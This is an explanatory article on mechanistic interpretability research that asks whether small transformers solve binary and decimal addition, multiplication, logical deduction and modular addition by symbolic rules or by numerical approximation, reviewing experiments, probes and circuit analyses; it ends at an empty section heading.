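# Symbolic rules or numerical approximation: how language models trained with chain of thought solve arithmetic and logic tasks

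## What counts as a symbolic rule and what as a numerical approximation

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Such models can add numbers and draw logical conclusions, although nobody programs them with the rules of addition or deduction. They develop their procedures during training, as an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these procedures. Some small models trained on arithmetic appear to convert digits into quantities and compute with an approximating function, while some small models trained on logic puzzles appear to look up rules and chain them together.

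A model that correctly answers 36 + 59 could have reached 95 in at least four ways. It could add the digits, getting 15 from 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It could represent both numbers as quantities, roughly as positions on a line, compute a position close to 95 and convert that back into digits. It could combine partial cues, such as that the result ends in 5 and that it lies in the nineties, neither of which is enough alone. Or it could have memorized the answer, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a large training set may well contain all their sums. An observer can therefore infer very little about the procedure from a correct answer.

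### How a transformer produces an answer

The models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind present-day language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the model, a token may be a word, a single digit or a whole number such as 36. A model that receives 36 as one token would have to recover the digits 3 and 6 before it could apply a carry rule.

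For each token the model looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, which leaves out some details of the architecture,

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $f_i^{l}$ that of the feed-forward layer. The running vector $h_i$ is the residual stream.

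Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, and it adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold (their "values") to the current one. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. Researchers call a subset of heads and MLPs, together with the connections between them, a circuit when they can trace a particular behaviour to it.

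After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. A model that writes 95 digit by digit from left to right must therefore write the 9 before the 5, so the carry from the units column must already have taken effect inside the layers.

Written steps relieve some of this pressure. If the model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later tokens can draw on that text through attention. The phrase "chain of thought" covers two ways to get such steps. In chain-of-thought training, the model learns from examples that contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer, so the steps shape the weights and can build a new mechanism. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks an already trained model to write out its working, by instruction or by example. This doesn't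 change the weights, so the model can only use what it learned in earlier training.

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained models to decide whether one implication follows from five others. They trained some models to answer with a single token, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and others to list the relevant implications in order before giving the verdict.

A line such as "6 + 9 = 15" is itself a small sum that a model might solve by rule, by estimate or from memory, so the steps alone do not show which strategy the model used.

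### Working definitions

The same two researchers, Davide Maltoni and Matteo Ferrara of the University of Bologna, described the two alternatives reasonably clearly in an earlier paper, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023). They asked how a small transformer learns to add and multiply binary numbers. One candidate was symbolic manipulation, by which they meant the procedure a processor carries out. For addition, this procedure needs only an eight-row table and the repeated passing of a carry to the next column. The table gives an output bit and a new carry for each combination of two input bits and an incoming carry.

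The paper calls the other candidate Encoding-Regression-Decoding. In this account, the model maps the input tokens to vectors that represent the values of the two numbers, computes a result vector from them with a fitted function (the "regression"), $\mathbf{v}_R = \mathrm{regress}(\mathbf{v}_A, \mathbf{v}_B)$, and maps the result back to tokens. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since the model has to produce the output one token at a time.

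A symbolic rule mechanism applies one operation to discrete items according to their position or role, regardless of which items fill it. The simplest example is the inference from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C", which holds equally well for K, F and D. Column addition differs slightly because the output digit depends on which digits are in the column, but the same addition table applies to every column, and the rest of the number matters only through the carry. In both cases, the mechanism should be exact on combinations that never occurred in training, provided it has learned the individual letters or digits and the positions in which they can appear.

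A fitted numerical function, by contrast, should do well close to its training data and worse further away. Closeness here means distance in a value space, an internal space where numbers of similar size lie near one another. The numbers 399 and 400 are neighbours in this space but share no digit, while 400 and 900 differ in only one digit but are 500 apart. Suppose a researcher removes from training every sum in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. A digit rule learned from other sums should work equally well on these, while a fitted function has to interpolate across the gap and should do worse there. If the researcher instead removes sums with similar digit strings, the missing cases are scattered in value space with training examples all around them, so a fitted function should do almost as well as before. Maltoni and Ferrara used this contrast in their binary experiments.

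The two methods can also produce different kinds of mistakes. A model that adds 36 + 59 column by column and drops the carry gets 85, while a model whose internal estimate is slightly off would more likely get 94 or 96.

These predictions only partly distinguish a rule from an approximation. An estimate within half a unit of 95 still decodes to 95, so a model that approximates can score perfectly on ordinary tests. Addition is also linear, so a regression that had found the right plane could extrapolate well beyond the training data. Failure inside a gap in the training data is therefore stronger evidence against a general rule than success there is for one.

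Maltoni and Ferrara apply a stricter standard to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Other researchers had found that a small transformer performs this task with trigonometric functions. Maltoni and Ferrara regard that as numerical approximation because the learned procedure does not carry over to a different modulus, whereas a symbolic implementation of the same equations could. This standard seems too strict as a general test, since a conventional program with the modulus written into its code would also fail it, and nobody would call that program a regression. The test does measure how much of the rule the model has left open as a variable.

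Memorisation, the storage of input-output pairs, fits neither definition. A model that has only memorised performs well on training examples and at chance on new ones. Memorisation is often a poor explanation for arithmetic. The binary models, for example, learned real sums far faster than the same kind of network could memorise random answers to the same inputs. It is a more plausible explanation for small tasks with few possible inputs.

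The remaining possibility is a collection of heuristics, partial rules that each narrow the answer without determining it. The cues "ends in 5" and "lies between 90 and 99" are a small example, and they show why such a collection is hard to classify. The first looks like a rule about symbols, while the second looks like a rough estimate of size. A model could use both at once, with no single algorithm behind them. Heuristics also differ from shortcuts, which are regularities in the training data that predict the answer without the intended reasoning. In one of the logic experiments, a model could tell valid from invalid conclusions by counting the distinct letters in the prompt, because of how the researchers had generated their examples.

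### Probes and causal interventions

Outputs alone often fail to separate these possibilities, so researchers also examine the vectors inside the network. They train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from those vectors, such as the size of the sum from the residual stream just before the answer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains this with an analogy. Someone who throws block letters into a pond might, with good enough equipment, work out the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word. In arithmetic, for example, if one weighted sum of a vector's entries yields 36 and another yields 59, adding the two sets of weights gives a probe that does the addition itself and reads out 95, even if the network has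 never added anything.

A causal intervention changes an internal vector and records what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner trace the reasoning to a philosophical account of causation in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A researcher might run the model on 46 + 59, take the vector thought to hold the value of the first number, and insert it at the same place in a run on 36 + 59. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 95 to 105. Deleting information is a cruder test. Maltoni and Ferrara report that their addition model could no longer compute correctly after they removed value information from its internal vectors. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a deletion can also damage other information that the same directions in the vector carry. Such damage is a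 much less plausible explanation when a swap changes the answer to 105 specifically, rather than to an arbitrary wrong answer.

### Two levels of description

Every transformer computes with numbers, but this may not rule out symbolic rules, since a single symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, may consist of many small numerical operations. Smolensky (1988) describes this relationship in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Connectionism is the approach that models thinking with networks of simple numerical units. In traditional models, Smolensky wrote, the basic elements are symbols, which refer to things and which the program operates on directly. In the networks he had in mind, the work of one symbol is divided among many "subsymbols", the activities of individual units, which take part only in numerical computation.

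Smolensky also pointed out that either kind of machine can simulate the other. A digital computer is physically a continuous system that behaves like a discrete one, and people routinely run neural networks on digital computers. He therefore asked at which level a complete, formal and precise account of a system's behaviour is available, since asking which kind of machine it is settles little.

Smolensky's example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. He and a colleague had built in the knowledge by hand, as many small constraints on which combinations of current, voltage and resistance can occur together. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reached the correct answer, as though it contained Ohm's law. Groups of its small numerical adjustments resembled the firing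 of rules, in nearly the order in which a rule-based program would apply them. When given contradictory information, however, it settled on a state that satisfied as many constraints as possible, even if that state broke Ohm's law, and with too little time it was more likely to make mistakes. Smolensky compared the numerical and rule-based descriptions to quantum and classical mechanics, because the higher-level description works well in its domain but only approximately outside it.

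He held that the rule-level account describes skilled, intuitive processing only roughly, but he expected it to match a network's behaviour quite closely when explicit rules are followed deliberately. Experiments have to determine whether a small transformer that has learned to chain implications more closely resembles intuitive processing or deliberate rule-following.

The objection is therefore much weaker. Calling a mechanism symbolic means claiming that a description of its items, roles and rules is enough to predict its outputs on new combinations and the effects of interventions, without considering how close the inputs are to the training data. Calling it numerical approximation means claiming that the prediction depends on that closeness. The circuit network also shows that the choice of tests can mislead researchers, because it would have looked like a system of rules if tested only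 on well-posed problems with plenty of time.

### The claim that strategy depends on the task

Maltoni and Ferrara thought regression was probably only one of the internal tools that large language models use when numbers are involved. They ended their arithmetic paper with a plan to study tasks that do not map easily onto regression, such as logical deduction, and they carried out that plan in a later study. In the small model they examined most closely, which had learned from step-by-step examples, they found attention circuits that retrieve and link rules. They contrasted this with the regressor-like behaviour of the arithmetic model.

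Maltoni and Ferrara conclude from the two results that language models may use different computational strategies depending on the task, ranging from symbolic rules to numerical approximation. Their caution is warranted because the studies differed in training as well as in task. The logic model learned from written steps, while the arithmetic models learned only from answers.

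## Small models trained on addition and multiplication

The arithmetic evidence in that comparison comes from a single family of experiments with binary numbers. Maltoni and Ferrara chose binary because it needs only five tokens, which keeps the network small enough to train from scratch in minutes, and because they could generate every possible problem. Both operands are whole numbers from 0 to 127, which take seven bits each, so there are $2^{14}$, or 16,384, ordered pairs.

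### The binary experiment

The prompt consists of the seven bits of one number, an operator and the seven bits of the other. The model answers with eight bits for a sum or fourteen for a product, without writing intermediate steps. Maltoni and Ferrara put the least significant bit first and padded every number with zeros, so 6 becomes 0110000 instead of the usual 110.

In this notation, 1 is 1000000, 126 is 0111111 and 127 is 1111111. The sum 1 + 126 is 11111110, which is 127. If the first bit of the second operand changes, the problem becomes 1 + 127 and the answer becomes 00000001, which is 128. The answer has grown by only 1, but all eight output bits have changed. Averaged over all problems, half of all single-bit changes in the input alter just one output bit, and about one in a thousand alters all eight. This extreme case still shows why a network cannot add by blending the answers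 to similar-looking prompts.

The main model was an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers processes the prompt and another generates the answer. It had six layers in each stack and about 701,000 trainable weights. Maltoni and Ferrara repeated most of the experiments with a 298,000-weight model built with nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of the single-stack design described earlier. They trained separate models for addition and multiplication, each on a random three quarters of the pairs, and tested them on the remaining 4,096. An answer counted as correct only if every bit was right.

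Addition took fewer than 50 passes through the training data and reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, while multiplication took about 250 passes and ended just under 99%. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the sums with random eight-bit strings, the same network needed 1,000 passes to reproduce 87.8% of its training set, and its accuracy on unseen prompts never rose. These results make pure memorisation unlikely, but they are equally consistent with a carry rule and a fitted function.

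### Encoding, regression, decoding

Maltoni and Ferrara gave three reasons for expecting their model to fit a numerical function rather than learn symbolic rules, before running any test that could distinguish the two. First, a transformer already converts its tokens into vectors. Second, a network would have to discover many steps to multiply binary numbers by the textbook method, which copies one operand once for every 1 in the other, shifts each copy and adds them all up. Third, another group had trained a small transformer to compute sines and square roots, and it seemed more plausible that this network had fitted a curve than that it had learned the standard procedures, which require series expansions or repeated refinement of a guess. These arguments are somewhat persuasive for multiplication but very weak for addition, where the whole rule fits in a table of eight rows.

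Under their hypothesis, Encoding-Regression-Decoding, the fitted function is the middle of three stages. Because the network has to produce its answer one bit at a time, Maltoni and Ferrara restated this stage in a form that amounts to

$$\mathbf{v}_i = f(i, \mathbf{v}_A, \mathbf{v}_B, \mathbf{c}_{i-1})$$

Here $f$ is the fitted function, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector for output bit $i$, and $\mathbf{c}_{i-1}$ encodes the output written so far. In this version, $\mathbf{v}_A$ and $\mathbf{v}_B$ are each a sequence of vectors, one per input bit, instead of a single magnitude. Each vector also encodes its bit's position.

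This restatement removes much of the contrast with a symbolic procedure. A function that receives each bit separately, along with the position to fill and its own earlier output, has all the information a column-by-column adder needs. The hypothesis remains distinct from a symbolic account only if the network computes with magnitudes at some intermediate stage.

The effect of output bit order illustrates the problem. When Maltoni and Ferrara wrote numbers with the most significant bit first, training took much longer and was less stable. They explain that a regressor benefits from its earlier output when the low bits come first. A carry rule would benefit at least as much, because the carry can be worked out from the input bits and the bits already written. Let $a_{i-1}$ and $b_{i-1}$ be the input bits of the previous column and $r_{i-1}$ its output bit. If the two input bits are equal, the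 carry out of that column is the same as either of them. If they differ, the carry is the opposite of $r_{i-1}$. In 1 + 127, the second column has inputs 0 and 1 and output 0, so the carry is 1. A network that writes the low bits first can therefore produce each new bit from five others (two in the current column, two in the previous column and the last bit it wrote) without passing a carry along the whole number internally.

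### Two holes in the training data

For the main behavioural test, Maltoni and Ferrara removed 4,096 pairs from training, chosen either by the similarity of their bit strings or by their values. They then compared how the model did on the missing pairs in each case.

The token region contains the 4,096 pairs whose prompts differ in the fewest bits from one chosen prompt, 1010101 and 0101010. These prompts look alike, but the numbers they represent are scattered. The value square contains every pair in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95, the middle of the range.

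| Model and task | Random split | Token region | Value square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, addition | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Encoder-decoder, multiplication | 98.9% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| nanoGPT, addition | 100% | 100% | 82.0% |
| nanoGPT, multiplication | about 100% | 99.9% | 80.6% |

Removing similar-looking prompts from the training data barely reduced accuracy, while removing a block of neighbouring values reduced it by 4.6 to 19.4 percentage points. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the network interpolates between values, as a fitted function would.

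The pattern is clear and holds for both architectures, but a confound in the design weakens the inference. The following argument is not in the paper and comes from writing the numbers in the square in binary. The numbers whose top two bits are 01 (largest bit first) are exactly 32 to 63, and those whose top two bits are 10 are exactly 64 to 95. The value square is therefore also the set of pairs in which each operand's top two bits are 01 or 10. Excluding it removes every training example of four of the sixteen possible combinations of these bits.

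How much this matters depends on how the network adds. A strict bit-by-bit adder uses only the two bits in a column and the incoming carry, and all eight combinations of these still occur in training at every column. For instance, the top column has inputs 0 and 0 and an incoming carry of 1 whenever one number starts with 00, the other starts with 01, and the column below carries. Such an adder should score 100% inside the square, so the observed drop is evidence that the network does not add this way, as Maltoni and Ferrara say.

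A network might instead learn a separate table for each output position, with groups of neighbouring bits as its entries. Under the five-bit rule described above, each table would have 32 rows. For the seventh output bit, the value square deletes eight of them, and the network has to fill them in from what it learned elsewhere. The token region deletes no rows, because a prompt can match the chosen prompt on any four bits and still differ from it on most of the other ten, so every row at every position keeps some training examples. Like regression, this account predicts damage from the value square and none from the token region, but it involves no quantities.

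Neither account alone explains the size of the drop. A network that had only memorised separate rows would have to guess the seventh bit throughout the square and would get about half of the sums right. The networks scored 93.7% and 82.0%, so they had learned most of what they needed for the gap from sums outside it. Missing table rows should cause errors in the top bits and leave the low bits intact, while a slightly wrong magnitude should cause errors in the low bits at least as often. The accuracies for this test count only whole answers, so they don't show which kind of error occurred.

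Removing a different set of training pairs would distinguish the accounts better. A researcher could remove every pair in which both numbers leave a remainder of 2, 3, 4 or 5 when divided by 8. This would again delete a quarter of the data and a quarter of the combinations of two neighbouring bits, but the bits would now be low in the number. Changing one number in a removed pair by at most two would give a pair still in the training data. A model that uses regression should therefore lose little accuracy on the removed pairs, while one that uses a table over groups of bits should do worse.

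### Distances, probes and deletions

Maltoni and Ferrara also ran the network on the 128 problems in which a number is added to itself and recorded the vectors after each layer. For each layer, they measured the distance between the vectors for every pair of problems. They then correlated these distances with the number of bits in which the two problems' inputs differ and with the numerical difference between those inputs. If a layer represents quantities, its distances should correlate with the numerical differences.

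In the first decoder layer of the addition model, the distances correlated strongly with the bit strings (0.964) and weakly with the values (0.246). By the third layer, the correlation had fallen to 0.610 for bit strings and risen to 0.889 for values. In the last layer, it was 0.962 for bit strings and 0.450 for values. The encoder layers changed very little, and the model still learned addition without the encoder's attention and feed-forward layers. Maltoni and Ferrara interpret the rise and fall in the correlation with values as the three stages of their hypothesis, with the regression around the third layer.

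This is probably the best evidence in the paper for a value space. If the code weighted all bits equally, its distances would follow those between bit strings, which correlate with numerical differences at only 0.339. Some part of the third layer must therefore weight the high bits more heavily than the low ones, as a representation of magnitude does.

However, the analysis covers only sums of the form A + A, the one family that a network could solve by copying. Doubling a binary number shifts it by one place, so each output bit is a copy of the input bit before it. The pattern was also much weaker for multiplication. The correlation with output values stayed between 0.378 and 0.546 across the decoder layers and was highest at the last one, where the bit code should have returned. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the network approximates the curved function by joining many flat pieces, which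 would disturb overall distances. That is possible, but if regression can also produce a weak correlation, the measurement can't count against regression in multiplication.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the sum from the third decoder layer. Its typical error was 0.28, small enough to identify the exact sum in most cases. They then removed the direction the probe used, repeated the procedure once to remove what was left, and ran the remaining layers. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%. When they removed the same amount of information along random directions, accuracy stayed at 100%.

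The probe by itself shows little, because it could be doing the addition itself. Binary makes this especially easy, since a number is a weighted sum of its bits:

$$A = a_0 + 2a_1 + 4a_2 + \dots + 64a_6$$

A linear probe applied to the raw prompt would recover A + B without error. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) demonstrates the same problem in a related task. She trained transformers on one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n + 1$. Linear probes recovered the remainder of $n$ after division by 16 perfectly from the trained encoder, but also from an encoder with random weights and from the raw digits. Probes did better on the trained encoder only for properties that combine several digits. They identified the leading digit of the result in 99.5% of cases from the trained encoder, 85.2%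 from the random one and 60.7% from the raw digits. She recommends random-weight and raw-digit baselines for any probe of digit tasks, and the binary study has neither.

The deletion is stronger evidence, but it doesn't clearly favour magnitudes over bits either. A layer could store the eight bits of the sum as zeros and ones along eight perpendicular directions. The direction that best predicts the value would then weight each bit by its power of two, so removing it would mostly destroy the high bits. For the sum 200, the top bit would drop from 1 to about −0.17, but the bit worth 8 would drop only to about 0.93. If later layers read anything below a half as 0, the model would get every sum from 128 upwards wrong, or about half of all pairs.

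The real network lost nearly all its accuracy, so this simple bit code doesn't fully explain how it works. But its score of 0.13% is below the 0.78% that a model would get by always answering 127. The edited network was systematically wrong, which suggests that the edit pushed its vectors into a region that the later layers were never trained on. The random control cannot rule this out, since a few random directions probably carry almost no information that the network uses. Removing the direction for a single output bit would have been a fairer comparison.

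Maltoni and Ferrara's model learned both tasks without any feed-forward layers, though more slowly. It reached 95% accuracy after 56 passes instead of 39 on addition, and after 398 instead of 137 on multiplication. It learned neither task without attention, or without information about position. The model's success without feed-forward layers fits awkwardly with the idea that those layers contain a regressor. Maltoni and Ferrara regard their hypothesis as compatible with work on larger models that places the numerical computation in the late feed-forward layers.

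### Carry circuits in other small models

Other researchers who examined the internals of small addition models found that the models carry digits. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer networks whose first layer mostly added digits in the same position. In the second layer, attention determined which positions needed a carried 1, and the feed-forward layer then added it. He found the same arrangement in three-layer networks and in small decoder-only models.

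*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that does five-digit addition by splitting it into digit-wise sub-tasks, such as adding two digits and recognising when a column produces a carry. The model could pass on a carry in simple cases but failed when the carry had to cascade through several columns, as in 44,445 + 55,555. A second model, with a different random starting point and training algorithm, had the same strengths and weakness. These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models estimate the size of the sum, because an estimate should be no worse at 100,000 than at any other sum of that magnitude, apart from the difficulty of writing a number at the boundary between five and six digits.

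Small transformers can learn to add and subtract accurately. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), 29 of 46 small models exceeded 99.99% accuracy on addition and subtraction with up to 13 digits, after training on data with extra difficult cases. These models write their answers from left to right, so they must work out each carry before writing the digits for the columns that produce it. According to the paper, they do this by reducing the uncertainty about each carry step by step, and the method is exact. The researchers confirmed this by swapping internal vectors on four worked examples, with matched controls. Different attention heads did the work in different models, but all the accurate models used the same basic procedure.

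These findings show that a transformer of modest size can learn column addition, so the architecture does not force it to use regression. They do not establish that the binary models also learned column addition, because those models differed in their digits, data and output order, and none of these studies applied the same circuit analysis to them.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez made a less direct comparison by varying the number system while keeping the arithmetic the same. When a model triples a number digit by digit in base 6, the carry out of each digit doesn't depend on the carry into it. In base 8, it does for some digits. For example, a 5 produces a carry of 1 if nothing is carried in, but 2 if a 1 is carried in, so a low digit can affect the highest digits of the result. Before training, she predicted that bases like 6 would need fewer examples. Her models reached 90% accuracy with about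 400 different training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

A further experiment replaced $3n + 1$ with $5n + 1$, which leaves the encoding of the input unchanged and is just as simple as a function of values. Training now took about 10,000 numbers in base 6 but fewer than 500 in base 10, where multiplication by 5 has the convenient carry property. The easier base was again the one with convenient carries. A supporter of Encoding-Regression-Decoding could attribute the earlier advantage of base 6 to digits that are easier to turn into values, but if a network computed in a value space, the two functions should have been about equally hard to learn in any given base. The experiment measured how much data a network needs, which is weaker evidence about the mechanism it learns, and the models were larger than the binary ones.

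### Shortcuts built from a few digits

A model can also work on digits without having learned column arithmetic. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024; revised journal version 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues argue that language models learn the simplest digit patterns that fit the data and add more complicated ones only as training requires. They used two pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly two and eight billion weights, rather than small networks trained from scratch. They trained these models further to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, and in the main experiments the models had to give the product without written steps.

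The framework, subgroup induction, asks how well a few input digits predict one output digit. A "subgroup" is a choice of input digits together with the output digit to predict. Take 27 × 38 = 1026. To predict the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, the method sets all others to zero and computes 7 × 8 = 56, which correctly gives 6. This works for every product, so the subgroup has the maximum quality of 1. For the first digit of 93 × 47 = 4371, keeping only the leading digits gives 90 × 40 = 3600. That predicts a 3 where the answer has a 4, close but not reliable. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the 7 depends on 8 × 3, on 4 × 9 and on the carry from 8 × 9, so no subgroup with only two digits can settle it. (The printed formula for quality compares whole numbers and would reject 56 for not being equal to 6. The worked examples compare only the digit in question, which is evidently what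 the formula should do.)

If models learn simple patterns first, the outer digits of a product should be easier for them than the middle ones. Deng and colleagues observed this difference, with accuracy above 95% at the first and last digits but only about 10%, the level of guessing, in the middle of longer products. Accuracy followed this U-shaped curve in both models and with training sets ranging from 6,480 to 64,800 examples.

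The last digit supports the digit-pattern interpretation better than the first digits do. A rough sense of magnitude cannot yield the last digit of a product, since neighbouring quantities end in different digits, so a model that gets it right almost every time must be using something like a digit rule. But people estimate 93 × 47 by computing 90 × 40, and a model that represents numbers as magnitudes would also get the first digits right before the rest. The U shape therefore fits a mixture of a digit rule for the last digits and an estimate for the first digits just as well as it fits digit patterns throughout.

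Deng and colleagues tested whether the models use a known algorithm by looking at partial products, the intermediate results of four multiplication methods. For 27 × 38, schoolbook multiplication produces 27 × 8 and 27 × 30. Training on whole products made the models better at the partial products of three methods at once, which would be odd if they followed just one of them. Training on partial products lowered accuracy on whole products for all four methods and both models, by between 0.2 and 20.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models do not compute with partial products. The drop in accuracy is not decisive evidence for this, because training a model on a new task often damages its earlier abilities, whether or not the tasks share a mechanism.

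They also changed the function the models had to learn. Multiplying every product by 2, 4 or 8, so that with a factor of 4 the answer to 13 × 10 became 520, changed accuracy by less than four points. Asking only for the sum modulo 10, which is its last digit, raised accuracy by 26.1 points in Gemma and 13.7 in Llama. A model that fits a smooth function of magnitude should also handle the rescaled products easily, so that result doesn't separate the accounts. But such a model should struggle with the last digit of a sum, which jumps from 9 back to 0 every ten units. The gain on that task is therefore evidence that the models use digit patterns, although part of it must come from having to get only one digit right instead of two or three.

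By "symbolic" in their title, Deng and colleagues mean that the models map digit symbols to digit symbols. They deny that the models learn the algorithm of multiplication, so they are not claiming a symbolic rule mechanism, in which one operation applies at every position. A collection of position-specific digit patterns is closer to the table over groups of bits that could explain the value square.

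### Learning from the top digit down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied which digits a model learns first, and their findings are closer to Maltoni and Ferrara's position. They trained a nanoGPT model with about ten million weights on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999. The model learned the thousands digit first and the units last, whereas a pupil learning column addition masters the units first because the higher columns need carries from the lower ones. The order stayed the same when the researchers reversed the output so that the units came first, when they used larger models, and when they used a pretrained model with a billion weights. When the task was to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, learning proceeded from both ends, much like the U shape that Deng and colleagues found.

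Zhao and colleagues give a statistical explanation. If one of the four addends ends in 7, the last digit of the sum is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, because the other three final digits are random. But a larger hundreds digit in any addend makes a larger thousands digit in the sum more likely. They prove that, with uniformly drawn addends, the thousands digit is the only output digit that a single input digit helps predict. Lower digits become partly predictable once the model knows the carry out of their column. If the units column carried nothing, its digits add up to at most 9, so a 7 among them leaves only 7, 8 or 9 as the result. The model can thus learn the top digit from simple correlations, then use what it has learned about carries to learn the next digit.

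The researchers tested this by replacing the top digit (thousands) in the training data with a random one. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, whose error rates stayed near 90%. Because the random targets might have disturbed the training, they also ran a version with correct data but no training signal for the thousands digit. The lower digits again stayed near 90% error over 800,000 training steps. Randomising the units digit did not prevent the model from learning the others. The dependence was weaker among the lower digits and with the ordinary output order, where a random hundreds digit slowed the learning of the tens and units about fivefold but did not stop it.

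Learning the top digits first resembles numerical approximation, since a model with only those digits right is already close to the answer. Zhao and colleagues plotted the difference between the true sum and the model's sum at several stages of training. The errors formed a bell curve around zero, with a spread of hundreds at the start and a few units after about 60,000 steps. The researchers compare the model to an approximation algorithm that keeps improving.

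The shape of the curve is only weak evidence for a value space. If a model had the upper digits right and guessed the last two, its errors would form a triangle centred on zero, which is hard to distinguish from a bell curve. The account based on correlations between digits also produces the same narrowing without any internal quantity. Accuracy on sums next to a round number is ambiguous too, because both estimation and a carry mechanism have trouble there. An estimate that is off by two can turn 2001 into 1999, changing every digit, and whether a sum is 999 or 1000 may depend on a single carry that runs through all the columns. Models trained on two addends scored slightly lower on such sums, at 98.03%, than on sums with a carry in every column, at 99.99%.

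The two studies also differ on output order. Maltoni and Ferrara's models learned much faster with the low bits first, while those of Zhao and colleagues learned faster overall with the high digits first. The number of addends may explain the difference. When two binary numbers are added, the next bit follows from five others, but the equivalent rule for four decimal numbers combines nine digits, none of which is informative alone. A model may well find the correlations in the high digits long before it finds that rule. If so, whether a network starts by approximating depends on how hard the local rule is to discover, and adding two binary numbers with the low bits first should be among the cases where it is easiest.

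Zhao and colleagues tracked only their models' outputs. A network could start by guessing the top digits well and later learn to compute carries exactly, and the order in which it learned the digits would not show this.

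## Modular addition and permutation groups

Researchers have traced most of the computation through the network for one arithmetic task, addition modulo a fixed number $P$. The model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $P-1$ and must give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $P$. For example, on a clock, where $P=12$, 10 + 3 makes 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $P=113$. Each prompt consisted of the tokens $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. Because every number was a single token, the network had no digits to align or carries to pass on. It also had no information about the numbers' size or order. Before training, the token for 5 was as unrelated to the token for 6 as to the token for 90, and the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the answers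 to the training examples.

### Adding angles

The network's method has three steps. First, the embedding places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number:

$$a \mapsto (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle between 0 and $P$. Next, the attention and feed-forward layers combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of $a+b$. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, two identities from school trigonometry give the result:

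$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha \cos\beta + \cos\alpha \sin\beta$$

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$. The values $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are constants that the network can store in its weights, so the last step is only a weighted sum.

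On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour spans 30 degrees. With 12 o'clock at angle zero, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 o'clock is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives $0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$, and the second gives $-0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. In the last step, the score is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for its neighbours, 12 and 2 o'clock, and −1 for 7 o'clock, on the opposite side.

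With 113 numbers on the circle and $k=1$, the right answer would score less than 0.002 above its neighbours. The main network in the study avoided this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full turn, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

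### Evidence from the weights and from training

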